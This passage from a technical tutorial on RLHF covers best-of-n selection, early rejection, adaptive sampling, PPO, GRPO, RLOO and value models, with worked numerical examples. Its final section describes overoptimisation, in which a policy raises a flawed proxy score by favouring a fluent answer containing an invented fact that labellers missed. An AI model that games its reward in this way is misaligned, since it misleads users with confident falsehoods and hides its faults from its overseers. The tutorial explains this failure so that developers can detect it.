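An outside judge may find even less improvement. Sun and colleagues selected answers with the scoring function ArmoRM and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare best-of-3,840 with best-of-120. The answer from the larger search would get the higher ArmoRM score in about 97 per cent of cases (3,840 out of 3,960). GPT-4-Turbo judged it better 76 per cent of the time for Mistral-7B, 59 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 53 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The instruction-tuned model had already learned to give good answers, which may be why 32 times as much sampling barely helped it.

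### Measuring every smaller n from one batch

A developer choosing n wants to know how quality changes as n grows. Nakano and colleagues found a way to use a single batch of 64 answers per prompt to estimate quality for every n from 1 to 64. Running best-of-n separately once for each value would take 2,080 answers per prompt.

The idea is to treat every subset of n answers in the batch as a possible run of best-of-n. Sort the batch of N answers by F, from the lowest, S₁, to the highest, S_N. Answer Sᵢ wins a subset if the subset contains it and takes its other n − 1 members from the i − 1 answers below it. If V is the quality of an answer according to a separate judge, the average over all subsets is

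$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, V(S_i)$$

Suppose a batch of four draws from the running example contains three As and one B, and V is the original score. Half of the six possible pairs contain the B, so the estimate for n = 2 is 0.5. Three of the four possible triples contain it, so the estimate for n = 3 is 0.75. The estimates for n = 1 and n = 4 are 0.25 and 1. The true averages for n = 1 to 4 are 0.5, 0.83, 1.06 and 1.21, so this batch's estimates are too low by chance, but averaged over many batches the estimates are correct. In practice the developer averages over many prompts. The estimates are noisiest when n is close to N, because they depend on very few answers, so N should be well above the largest n of interest.

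V should be a different function from F, because selecting outputs by F always improves their score under F. Nakano and colleagues used a second scoring function, trained on separate data. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected it to overestimate the improvement at larger n, once selection began to favor outputs that both functions overrate.

### What selection cannot find

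An answer with probability p under the reference policy appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An even chance of drawing it requires about 0.69/p draws, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 3/p. C, with a probability of 0.1, needs 7 draws for an even chance and 29 for a 95 per cent chance. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 needs about 6,900 and 30,000 draws, respectively.

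When the best answer is rare, best-of-n results can seem to have reached their limit before that answer appears. Beirami and colleagues worked through a case with five possible answers, in which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence levels off at a small n and starts to rise again only near n = 10,000. A developer who stopped on the plateau would have no sign that a better answer existed.

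Theorists call the relevant property of the reference policy its coverage. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) measures it by squaring each answer's probability under a target policy, dividing by its probability under the reference policy, and adding up the results. For a target policy that always gives C, which has probability 0.1 under the reference policy, the total is 1/0.1 = 10. For one that always gives an answer the reference policy never produces, the total is infinite, and best-of-n cannot select that answer however large n is. In that case, improving the scoring function does not help, and a developer has to change the policy, the prompt or the temperature.

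Best-of-n selection cannot repair an answer or combine the good opening of one with the good ending of another. In blockwise best-of-n, the system generates several candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally reaches similar trade-offs between score and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller, but the scoring function has to evaluate unfinished text.

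### Computation and delay

Memory often limits best-of-n because the GPU stores intermediate results for every answer in progress. Sun and colleagues could fit 120 answers at once on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. For best-of-480, they needed either four GPUs or four batches in a row on one GPU, which would quadruple the waiting time.

Sun and colleagues say that n has little effect on delay as long as everything runs in parallel. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, disagree for servers that handle many users at once. Some of the n answers may have to wait for server capacity, and the extra text slows each generation step slightly for every user. The system also cannot choose until the longest answer is complete. If answer lengths were normally distributed with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the longest of ten would average 454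 tokens and the longest of a hundred 551. The claim by Sun and colleagues is therefore more accurate for a dedicated machine than for a busy public service.

### Dropping weak answers early

A bad answer is often recognizable well before it ends. Sun and colleagues compared two answers to a question about how to hack into a bank account. One began by refusing, and the other began by describing how hackers start. The refusal scored higher both when the answers were unfinished (2.92 versus −1.88) and when they were complete (8.19 versus −0.50).

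Speculative rejection starts with far more answers than the GPU could finish. When memory is about to run out, the system scores the unfinished answers and drops a set fraction with the lowest scores, repeating this until the remaining answers are complete. In one example with 1,000 answers, stopping every answer whose score at 256 tokens was below the eventual winner's would have saved 85.5 per cent of the tokens. This is an ideal figure, since nobody knows the winner's early score in advance.

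In tests with Llama-3-8B and a seven-billion-parameter scoring function, the method reached scores on one GPU that ordinary best-of-n would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach with a similar delay. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers and so gives the method fewer chances to drop any of them. In comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the method's answers beat those of best-of-120 in 66 per cent of cases on average, while best-of-3,840 beat the same baseline in 63 per cent. With Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3,840 had the higher rate against that baseline, at 76 per cent compared with 69 per cent for the method.

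Some of the saving may come from better software. Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for their own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function, and they attribute part of an unexpectedly large speed-up in a related test to that function. The method also relies on the scoring function, which was trained on complete answers, to score partial answers sensibly. It may discard an answer that starts poorly but would have finished well.

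*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies the idea to step-by-step reasoning. Its method generates the first tokens of each candidate step, scores them with a model trained to judge partial solutions, and completes only the best. The first phase can use a large batch because the partial steps use little memory.

### Drawing only as many answers as needed

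A fixed n spends as much on an easy prompt as on a hard one. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, instead draw one answer at a time and stop when another is no longer worth its cost. If c is the cost of an answer in points of score, the best rule is to stop at the first answer that scores at least τ, where τ solves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, F(x,y) - \tau)\big] = c$$

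At this threshold, one more draw is expected to gain exactly what it costs.

In the running example with c = 0.2, τ is 0.75, so the system stops at the first B or C. It draws 2.5 answers on average and reaches a mean score of 1.25, slightly higher than best-of-4, which draws four. But because the rule never returns A, it moves the policy further, with a KL divergence of 0.916 nats compared with 0.522 for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues found more generally that sampling until a threshold raises the score more for a given number of draws, while best-of-n has the better win rate for a given divergence.

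In practice nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance, and one threshold cannot work for every prompt because the scores have no common zero. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold as the answers come in, and lean towards generating another answer when they have seen only a few. To make prompts comparable, they convert each answer's score into the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that it would be preferred to an answer at the prompt's estimated 99th percentile. On two public sets of prompts, the method matched the scores of best-of-n with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers.

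The number of samples saved also varies with the model. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested a controller that varied the number of samples on school mathematics problems. The controller used 29.7 per cent fewer samples than a fixed 16 with Phi-3-medium, but only 14.4 per cent fewer with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A developer would also need to compare accuracy, which sample counts don't measure.

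Drawing answers one after another saves computation but makes the user wait. Jacobson and colleagues consider this impractical for most live services and allow only two batches. After the first, the system looks at the percentile u of the best answer so far among all answers the model might give to that prompt. A second batch of m answers is expected to raise this percentile by

$$(1-u) - \frac{1-u^{m+1}}{m+1}$$

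With m = 4, the expected gain is 6.6 percentile points if the best answer so far is at the 80th percentile, and 0.5 points if it is at the 95th. The system draws the second batch only if the gain outweighs the expected computation and delay. It predicts the delay from how long the first batch took, so it stops sooner when the server is busy, without measuring the load.

In simulations, this rule saved at least as much as rules that ignored delay. It saved more when delays varied widely but the first batch's delay was a good predictor of the second's. The simulations gave the rule the exact expected delay, which a real system would have to estimate from its logs. Jacobson and colleagues also assume that few other users run the same rule, because the decisions of many such users would change the load.

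### Selecting with a pairwise judge

A judge that compares two answers at a time gives no scores to sort, but two procedures can use it to pick a winner from 16 answers with 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the answers and compares the current winner with each new answer in turn. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a knockout tournament.

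The knockout is the better choice when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in any pair 90 per cent of the time. In a knockout of 16 answers, the best one has to win four matches, so it wins the knockout 66 per cent of the time. If each new answer is instead compared with the running winner, the best one may have to win as many as 15 matches, depending on its place in the order, and it wins overall only 46 per cent of the time on average. The knockout is also faster because the matches in each round can run in parallel, so it takes four rounds instead of 15 matches in a row.

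*Reward Reasoning Model* also asks the judge about each pair several times and takes the majority verdict. If the three verdicts on each match were independent, the best of 16 would win 89 per cent of the time, and the process would take 45 judgments. Repeated verdicts from the same model tend to share its biases, so the real improvement will be smaller.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of learning from noisy comparisons, describes a knockout algorithm that, with high probability, finds an answer that loses to any other at most slightly more than half the time. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of answers, and it quadruples when the permitted margin above half is halved. The guarantee requires consistent preferences. If the preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on how the answers are paired.

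Tournaments do not reduce the computation needed to generate the answers. They are worth using instead of a scalar head only when the pairwise judge is accurate enough to justify the extra computation.

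## Training the model against the score with PPO

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. Training against the score with PPO can raise the probability far more than that, so the training objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### The objective and its ideal solution

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective from the first section is

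$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[F(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{F(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{F(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, write the objective as one sum over answers and substitute the formula for π*. The terms rearrange into

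$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

In the running example with 1/β = 1.3, the three answers have weights of 0.6, 0.3 × e^1.3 = 1.101 and 0.1 × e^2.6 = 1.346. Dividing by their sum, 3.047, gives probabilities of 0.197, 0.361 and 0.442. The mean score is 1.245 and the KL divergence is 0.504 nats. Best-of-4 has a slightly higher KL divergence, 0.522 nats, and a slightly lower mean score, 1.214.

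| β | A | B | C | Mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.760 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.064 | 0.297 |
| 0.769 | 0.197 | 0.361 | 0.442 | 1.245 | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.587 | 1.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.301 |

An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero for every β.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 answers of 50 tokens. But the formula can be solved for the score F(x,y), which equals β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the common term cancels. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*,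 found that the scores implied by DPO ranked held-out pairs less accurately than ordinary scoring functions trained on the same data in the same order, at all three model sizes they tried.

### From the objective to a gradient

To improve the policy by small steps, training needs the gradient of the objective with respect to the weights θ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

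$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad R(x,y) = F(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

R also depends on the weights, but this dependence averages out to zero. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. The system draws answers and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its R. This algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

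The gradient estimates are noisy, and the lack of a fixed zero point for the scores makes them noisier. In the running example at the start of training, with one adjustable number per answer, the true gradient has a squared length of 0.135, while an estimate from one sampled answer has a variance of 0.63. With the equivalent scores of 7, 8 and 9, the variance would be 34, and the update would sharply raise the probability of whichever answer the policy sampled.

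Subtracting the policy's mean score from each score cuts the variance to 0.25 in both cases. The subtracted number, called a baseline, leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled answer. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an answer did than expected. The algorithms in this section differ mainly in how they choose the baseline and how they limit the size of an update.

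### One PPO iteration

PPO treats each token as a separate action. The state s_t consists of the prompt and the tokens before position t. In each iteration, the current policy, π_old, first writes an answer to every prompt in a batch. The system stores the probability of each token, and the scoring function F scores each complete answer at its last token.

Next the system turns the score and the penalty into a reward for every token:

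$$r_t = -\beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} F(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

Added up over the answer, these rewards equal R(x,y).

A second network, the value model, supplies the baseline. Its output V(s_t) predicts the sum of the rewards still to come. The system compares successive predictions and combines the differences by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

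$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

V is zero after the last token. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but Lambert explains that language model training almost never does, because the score applies to the whole answer.

Suppose answer C is three tokens long, counting the end marker, and β is 0.1. Earlier training has doubled C's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, entirely by doubling the probability of its first token. That token's penalty is therefore 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

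| Token | Reward | Value before the token | δ | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.07 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Second | 0 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| End marker | 2.00 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first token gets the most credit because the expected score rose most after the policy chose it. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward received from that token on, minus V(s_t). A smaller λ makes the advantage depend more on the value model, which reduces noise but introduces that model's errors.

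Finally the system updates the policy, usually several times on the same batch. From the second update on, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, so PPO works with the ratio of each token's new and old probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \text{objective} = \min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

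With a clip range ε of 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of 2 and has already become 1.5 times as likely. Multiplying the advantage by the ratio gives 3.0 without clipping and 2.4 with it. The objective uses the smaller value, 2.4. Making the token even more likely would not raise this value, so the token's gradient is zero.

| Advantage | Ratio | Plain | Clipped | Objective | Effect of the update |
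|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | makes the token more likely |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | makes the token less likely |

PPO's clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors. If other updates have pushed the probability the wrong way, the token still contributes its full gradient.

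The clip limits how much the policy changes in one batch. The new policy then becomes π_old and the ratios start again at 1, so changes can accumulate. A token that became 20 per cent more likely in each of ten batches would be 6.2 times as likely at the end. The KL penalty limits this drift because it compares the policy with the reference policy.

The value model learns from the same batch by reducing the squared difference between V(s_t) and a target, which is the advantage plus the old prediction. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* explains that the scoring function stays frozen to keep the goal fixed, while the value model has to be updated along with the policy because the policy's expected score changes with every update.

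### Four models in memory

PPO trains the policy and the value model, and it also needs the reference policy and the scoring function, which stay fixed. If each of the four models has seven billion two-byte weights, together they take up 56 gigabytes, before counting gradients and optimiser state. Even with eight H100 GPUs, Huang and colleagues moved the reference policy and the scoring function to CPU memory in their largest runs, which used models with 6.9 billion parameters.

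The value model usually starts as a copy of the scoring function, a practice Lambert traces to InstructGPT. The copy's scores are already useful for finished answers but not yet for unfinished ones, because fitting trains the score only at the end marker. Huang and colleagues found that their scoring functions gave almost every earlier token a negative number, and a value model copied from one starts with the same numbers. Other developers start from the supervised model and attach a new head with random weights.

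A poor value model can spoil the first policy updates, so some projects train the value model before updating the policy. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work at a command line, does this with one full pass through a set of tasks. It checks the result with explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. In one set of runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39 when the value model's learning rate was ten times the policy's, meaning the variance of the errors was 40 times that of the returns. It was 0.11 when the learning rate was twenty times the policy's. The value model can take larger steps than the policy because it is trained by ordinary regression.

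### Settings and details that decide whether a run works

Huang and colleagues reimplemented the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues from scratch with Pythia models and documented more than 20 details that affected the result.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers in total | 1,000,000 | length of the run |
| Answers per batch | 512 | noise in each update |
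| Passes over each batch | 4 | how much the run reuses its samples |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | size of each step |
| KL weight β | 0.05 | price of a nat of movement |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | movement per batch |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | reliance on the value model |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | variety of the samples |

These settings amount to about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with them produced summaries that GPT-3.5 rated above human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than the supervised model's, but they still won more often when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

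An answer that hits the length limit has no end marker, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1, which trains the policy to finish in time. This works only if finished answers usually score higher. In one example they print, the 6.9-billion-parameter scoring function gives the small supervised model's summary −3.4, so on such a prompt a policy would score higher by never stopping. Many programs also use the end marker to pad short answers to a common length. Supervised fine-tuning then ignores the real end markers along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop.

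Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be disabled. Otherwise, the same token gets a different probability each time the system computes it, so the ratio is no longer 1 at the first update and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

Modern systems have a similar problem because they generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities even with the same model weights. Lambert describes the common remedy of weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a constant such as 2. Small differences add up over thousands of tokens, so the mismatch matters most for long answers.

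Before each update, PPO implementations usually shift and rescale the advantages in the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling the rewards too is optional. When Huang and colleagues rescaled them, the summaries became shorter and won less often, but the win rate at equal length was about the same.

How a program averages the loss also affects answer length. If it first averages over the tokens of each answer, a token in a four-token answer gets a weight of 1/4, and a token in a seven-token answer gets 1/7. Each token in a bad answer is therefore penalized less if the answer is long. Averaging over all tokens in the batch instead gives every token the same weight.

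The right λ depends on the length of the answers. In GAE, the final outcome contributes to the first token's advantage with a weight of λ raised to the number of remaining tokens. With λ = 0.95, that weight is 7 per cent for the 53-token summaries of Huang and colleagues, and less than one part in 100 billion for a 500-token answer. The training signal for the early tokens of a long answer would then come almost entirely from the value model's estimates. Recent work therefore raises λ with the answer length H, using λ = 1 − 1/(αH). With α = 1.5, the final outcome keeps a weight of about one half at the first token, however long the answer is.

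### Signs of a failing run

The training score is a poor way to detect failures, because many of them raise it. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with one-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and the full objective, including the KL penalty, was higher than in the other runs. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time, and the policy had begun to write sentences with no spaces between the words.

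This could happen because, at β = 0.05, the penalty was only 2.5 points for a KL divergence of 50 nats and 4.25 points for 85 nats, so a policy that raised its score by more than that still had a net gain. The small scoring function was also unreliable, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the two larger functions.

| What to watch | Normal course | Warning signs |
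|---|---|---|
| Score F | rises fast, then slowly | flat from the start; sudden fall |
| KL divergence | grows gradually from 0 | jumps to tens of nats on short answers; average stays below 0 |
| Answer length | changes slowly | climbs to the limit; shrinks to a few words |
| Entropy | changes slowly | drops towards 0; rises sharply |
| Share of clipped tokens | a few per cent | keeps growing |
| Explained variance | rises towards 1 | at or below 0 |
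| Sampled answers | read better | repeated phrases, missing spaces, flattery, unfinished endings |

If the score never rises, the learning rate may be too low, the rewards may have a bug, or the policy's own answers may all get nearly the same score. If the score falls suddenly, usually along with a jump in the share of clipped tokens, the updates are probably too large. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) shows such a collapse in Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO, an algorithm that uses the same clipped ratio. Reusing each batch more often made the score rise faster at first, but the share of clipped tokens grew, and at eight or more passes training collapsed for most of the models. Clipping therefore does not make heavy reuse safe, and the simplest fix is to take fewer passes over each batch.

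The KL divergence in a training log is an estimate, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over sampled answers. This log ratio can be negative for a single answer. Under the ideal policy with 1/β = 1.3, sampling A gives −1.11, B 0.19 and C 1.49, and their weighted average is the true divergence, 0.504. The true divergence is never negative, so an average that stays below zero over many batches means the system is computing some probability wrongly. The divergence also adds up over tokens, so interpreting it requires knowing the answer's length. Fifty nats is almost one nat per token in a 53-token summary but only 0.05 in an answer of 1,000 tokens.

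Entropy measures how varied the policy's answers are. For one prompt, it is the average of −ln π(y|x) over the policy's answers. In the running example, it is 0.90 nats under the reference policy, 1.05 under the ideal policy with 1/β = 1.3, and 0 for a policy that always answers C. The ideal policy's entropy differs from the reference policy's, so some change during training is harmless. But when entropy approaches zero, all the samples for a prompt are alike, every advantage is close to zero, and training can no longer find better answers. A sharp rise in entropy usually means that the text is becoming incoherent.

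Answer length is the easiest signal to read. Scoring functions that favour long answers push the policy towards the length limit, while one PPO run described below ended with replies of about 16 tokens. The most reliable check is to read the policy's answers to the same few dozen prompts at every checkpoint, which would have made the missing spaces in the runs above obvious. An independent judge, human or machine, helps with failures that are harder to see. Saved checkpoints let a developer go back to a point before the decline.

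### Leaving out the value model and the clip

PPO was designed for agents that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin the policy. A language model is a much more stable starting point after supervised fine-tuning. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that most of PPO's components are therefore unnecessary in RLHF.

They began by removing parts. In their PPO runs, λ = 1 gave the highest scores, and every reduction in λ made the results worse. Clipping affected fewer than 5 per cent of the updates on average, and turning it off did no harm. They then went back to REINFORCE, which treats the whole answer as one action and needs no value model. Its simplest baseline is the average score over the run so far. A better one, called leave-one-out or RLOO, draws k answers to the same prompt and uses the average of the others as the baseline for each:

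$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Because an answer's own score is not part of its baseline, the estimate stays unbiased.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries and on HH, a dataset of conversations in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with the original answers in each dataset.

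| Method | Summaries, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The simpler methods win in every comparison, but the size of the gaps is doubtful. On the HH data, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies of 16.5 tokens on average, while the REINFORCE and RLOO models wrote between 47 and 61. A developer watching the signs above would have stopped that run and changed the settings. The PPO result on summaries also looks low. Huang and colleagues came close to 80 per cent with PPO on the same task, using a Pythia model of the same size, although with a different judge. The experiment does establish that a policy can do well on a learned score without a value model or clipping,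 both of which most developers in 2024 assumed they needed. The researchers did not use human judges or study overoptimisation.

The result on clipping also depends on how often a run reuses its samples. If the system updates the policy only once per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. The more often a run reuses its samples, the more it needs some limit on how far the policy moves.

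### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops the value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers, and the advantage of each is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{F(x,y_i) - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. The standard version adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

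In the first section, best-of-4 drew A, A, B and A and returned B. PPO training learns from all four draws. The table gives the advantages for the original scores and for the same scores shrunk to a tenth.

| | A, original | B, original | A, squeezed | B, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −0.33 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| GRPO | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| GRPO without the division | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

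Without the division by the group's standard deviation, GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by (G − 1)/G, so the two methods are practically the same. With the division, a group of nearly equal scores counts as much as a group with wide gaps. This keeps training moving when scores are close together, a situation that slows other methods. But if the small differences are only errors of the scoring function, the division enlarges those errors. The risk is greater with a learned score than with a right-or-wrong reward. Four right or four wrong answers have identical rewards and contribute nothing to the update, while four equally good answers almost never get exactly the same learned score.

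Other variants change the ratio. In very large models, the ratios of single tokens can vary widely, and the clip then removes the gradient from only some tokens in an answer. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, corrected for length. CISPO limits each token's weight but keeps every token's gradient. Lambert notes that both come from organisations training large mixture-of-experts models, and that smaller experiments have less to gain from them.

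### When a value model is worth its cost

By 2026, most developers had left the value model out. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes computing a baseline from several answers per prompt as the standard way to train reasoning models. In RLHF with a learned score, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization* likewise compared its method with RLOO using two answers per prompt. Interest in value models has since returned because agents now work through tasks that take tens of thousands of tokens, and it is hard to tell from one score for such a long attempt which step went wrong.

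*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of PPO and GRPO so far, with more than 1,200 runs, including 96 with language models. The researchers varied the number of answers per update and kept everything else as equal as possible. On mathematics, with a three-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO tied or led with 1,024 or more. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048.

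They explain the pattern by how closely an estimated gradient points in the direction of the true one. If B is the number of answers per update, the expected cosine of the angle between the two is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where ν measures the noise and c is the limit that the estimate reaches with unlimited samples. The errors of a value model lower c, while its finer credit for each token can lower ν. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 512 answers, the cosines are 0.57 for PPO and 0.34 for GRPO. With 16,384 they are 0.79 and 0.90, and the lines cross at about 5,700. In control tasks, where the researchers could measure the true gradient, the formula fitted well. The noise grew with the length of the task, which is why GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer ones.

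A value model also requires computation, and whether PPO or GRPO uses less overall again depends on scale. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29 per cent less computation.

Value models may improve further, because ordinary training leaves them with a specific weakness. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, took unfinished solutions to mathematics problems, let the policy complete each one many times and counted how often it succeeded. The chance of success often changed sharply from one step to the next, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat. When the only reward comes at the end and λ is 1, every token of an answer has the same target, and the squared error of T predictions v_t splits into two parts:

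$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within an answer. In the three-token example, ignoring the small KL penalty, predictions of 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8 against a target of 2 have a loss of 0.613. Predicting their average, 1.33, at every token would lower the loss to 0.444, although the rising predictions are more informative. With enough samples from every state, the correct values would still minimise the loss, but most unfinished answers are sampled only once. Li and colleagues found that training the value model on three well-separated positions per answer reduced its errors by 11 to 36 per cent, depending on the position, and improved the policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead proposes a value model that writes out its reasoning before it predicts. The paper also reports that methods with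 a value model learn more from each sample.

These three studies took their rewards from checked answers and tests, not from a learned preference score. Wei and colleagues also gave the value model the reference solution, which doesn't exist for most of the open-ended requests RLHF is meant for. Li and colleagues' loss formula applies to any reward given at the end of an answer, so the flattening probably occurs in RLHF too. For a chat model that writes answers of a few hundred tokens, with hundreds of samples per update, RLOO or GRPO is a more sensible starting point than PPO because it needs one fewer model and has fewer settings to get wrong. PPO's value model becomes more attractive as each attempt gets longer and takes more compute to sample.

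## Deciding how hard to optimise

A policy is overoptimised when its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. This can happen in both selection and training. Researchers call F's score the proxy score, and the score of a more trusted judge the gold score. A developer wants to stop near the peak of the gold score, but can't tell from the proxy score where that peak is.

### Overoptimisation in the running example

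So far we have assumed that the scores 0, 1 and 2 in the running example are correct. Suppose instead that C is a fluent answer with an invented fact that the labellers missed, and that careful reviewers would score A, B and C at 0, 1 and −1. F is unchanged, so best-of-n makes the same selections.

| n | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality | Preferred to an ordinary answer, as F predicts | Preferred to an ordinary answer, by careful reviewers |
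|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 57% | 51% |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.18 | 65% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.55 | −0.16 | 72% | 43% |
| 16 | 1.81 | −0.63 | 76% | 33% |

With two draws, selection mainly replaces A with B, which is a real improvement. With more draws, C appears more often, and it is selected whenever it appears. By n = 16, the proxy score has more than tripled, but reviewers would prefer an ordinary answer to the selected one two times out of three.

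Training does worse on this prompt. The ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective has a true quality of 0.16 at β = 2, 0.04 at β = 1 and −0.39 at β = 0.5, all below the reference policy's 0.20. The weight it gives an answer grows exponentially with the score, so the most overrated answer gains the most.

Testing F on more judgments from the same labellers would not reveal the problem, because those judgments contain the same mistake and F predicts them as well as any function can.

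### The evidence from human judges

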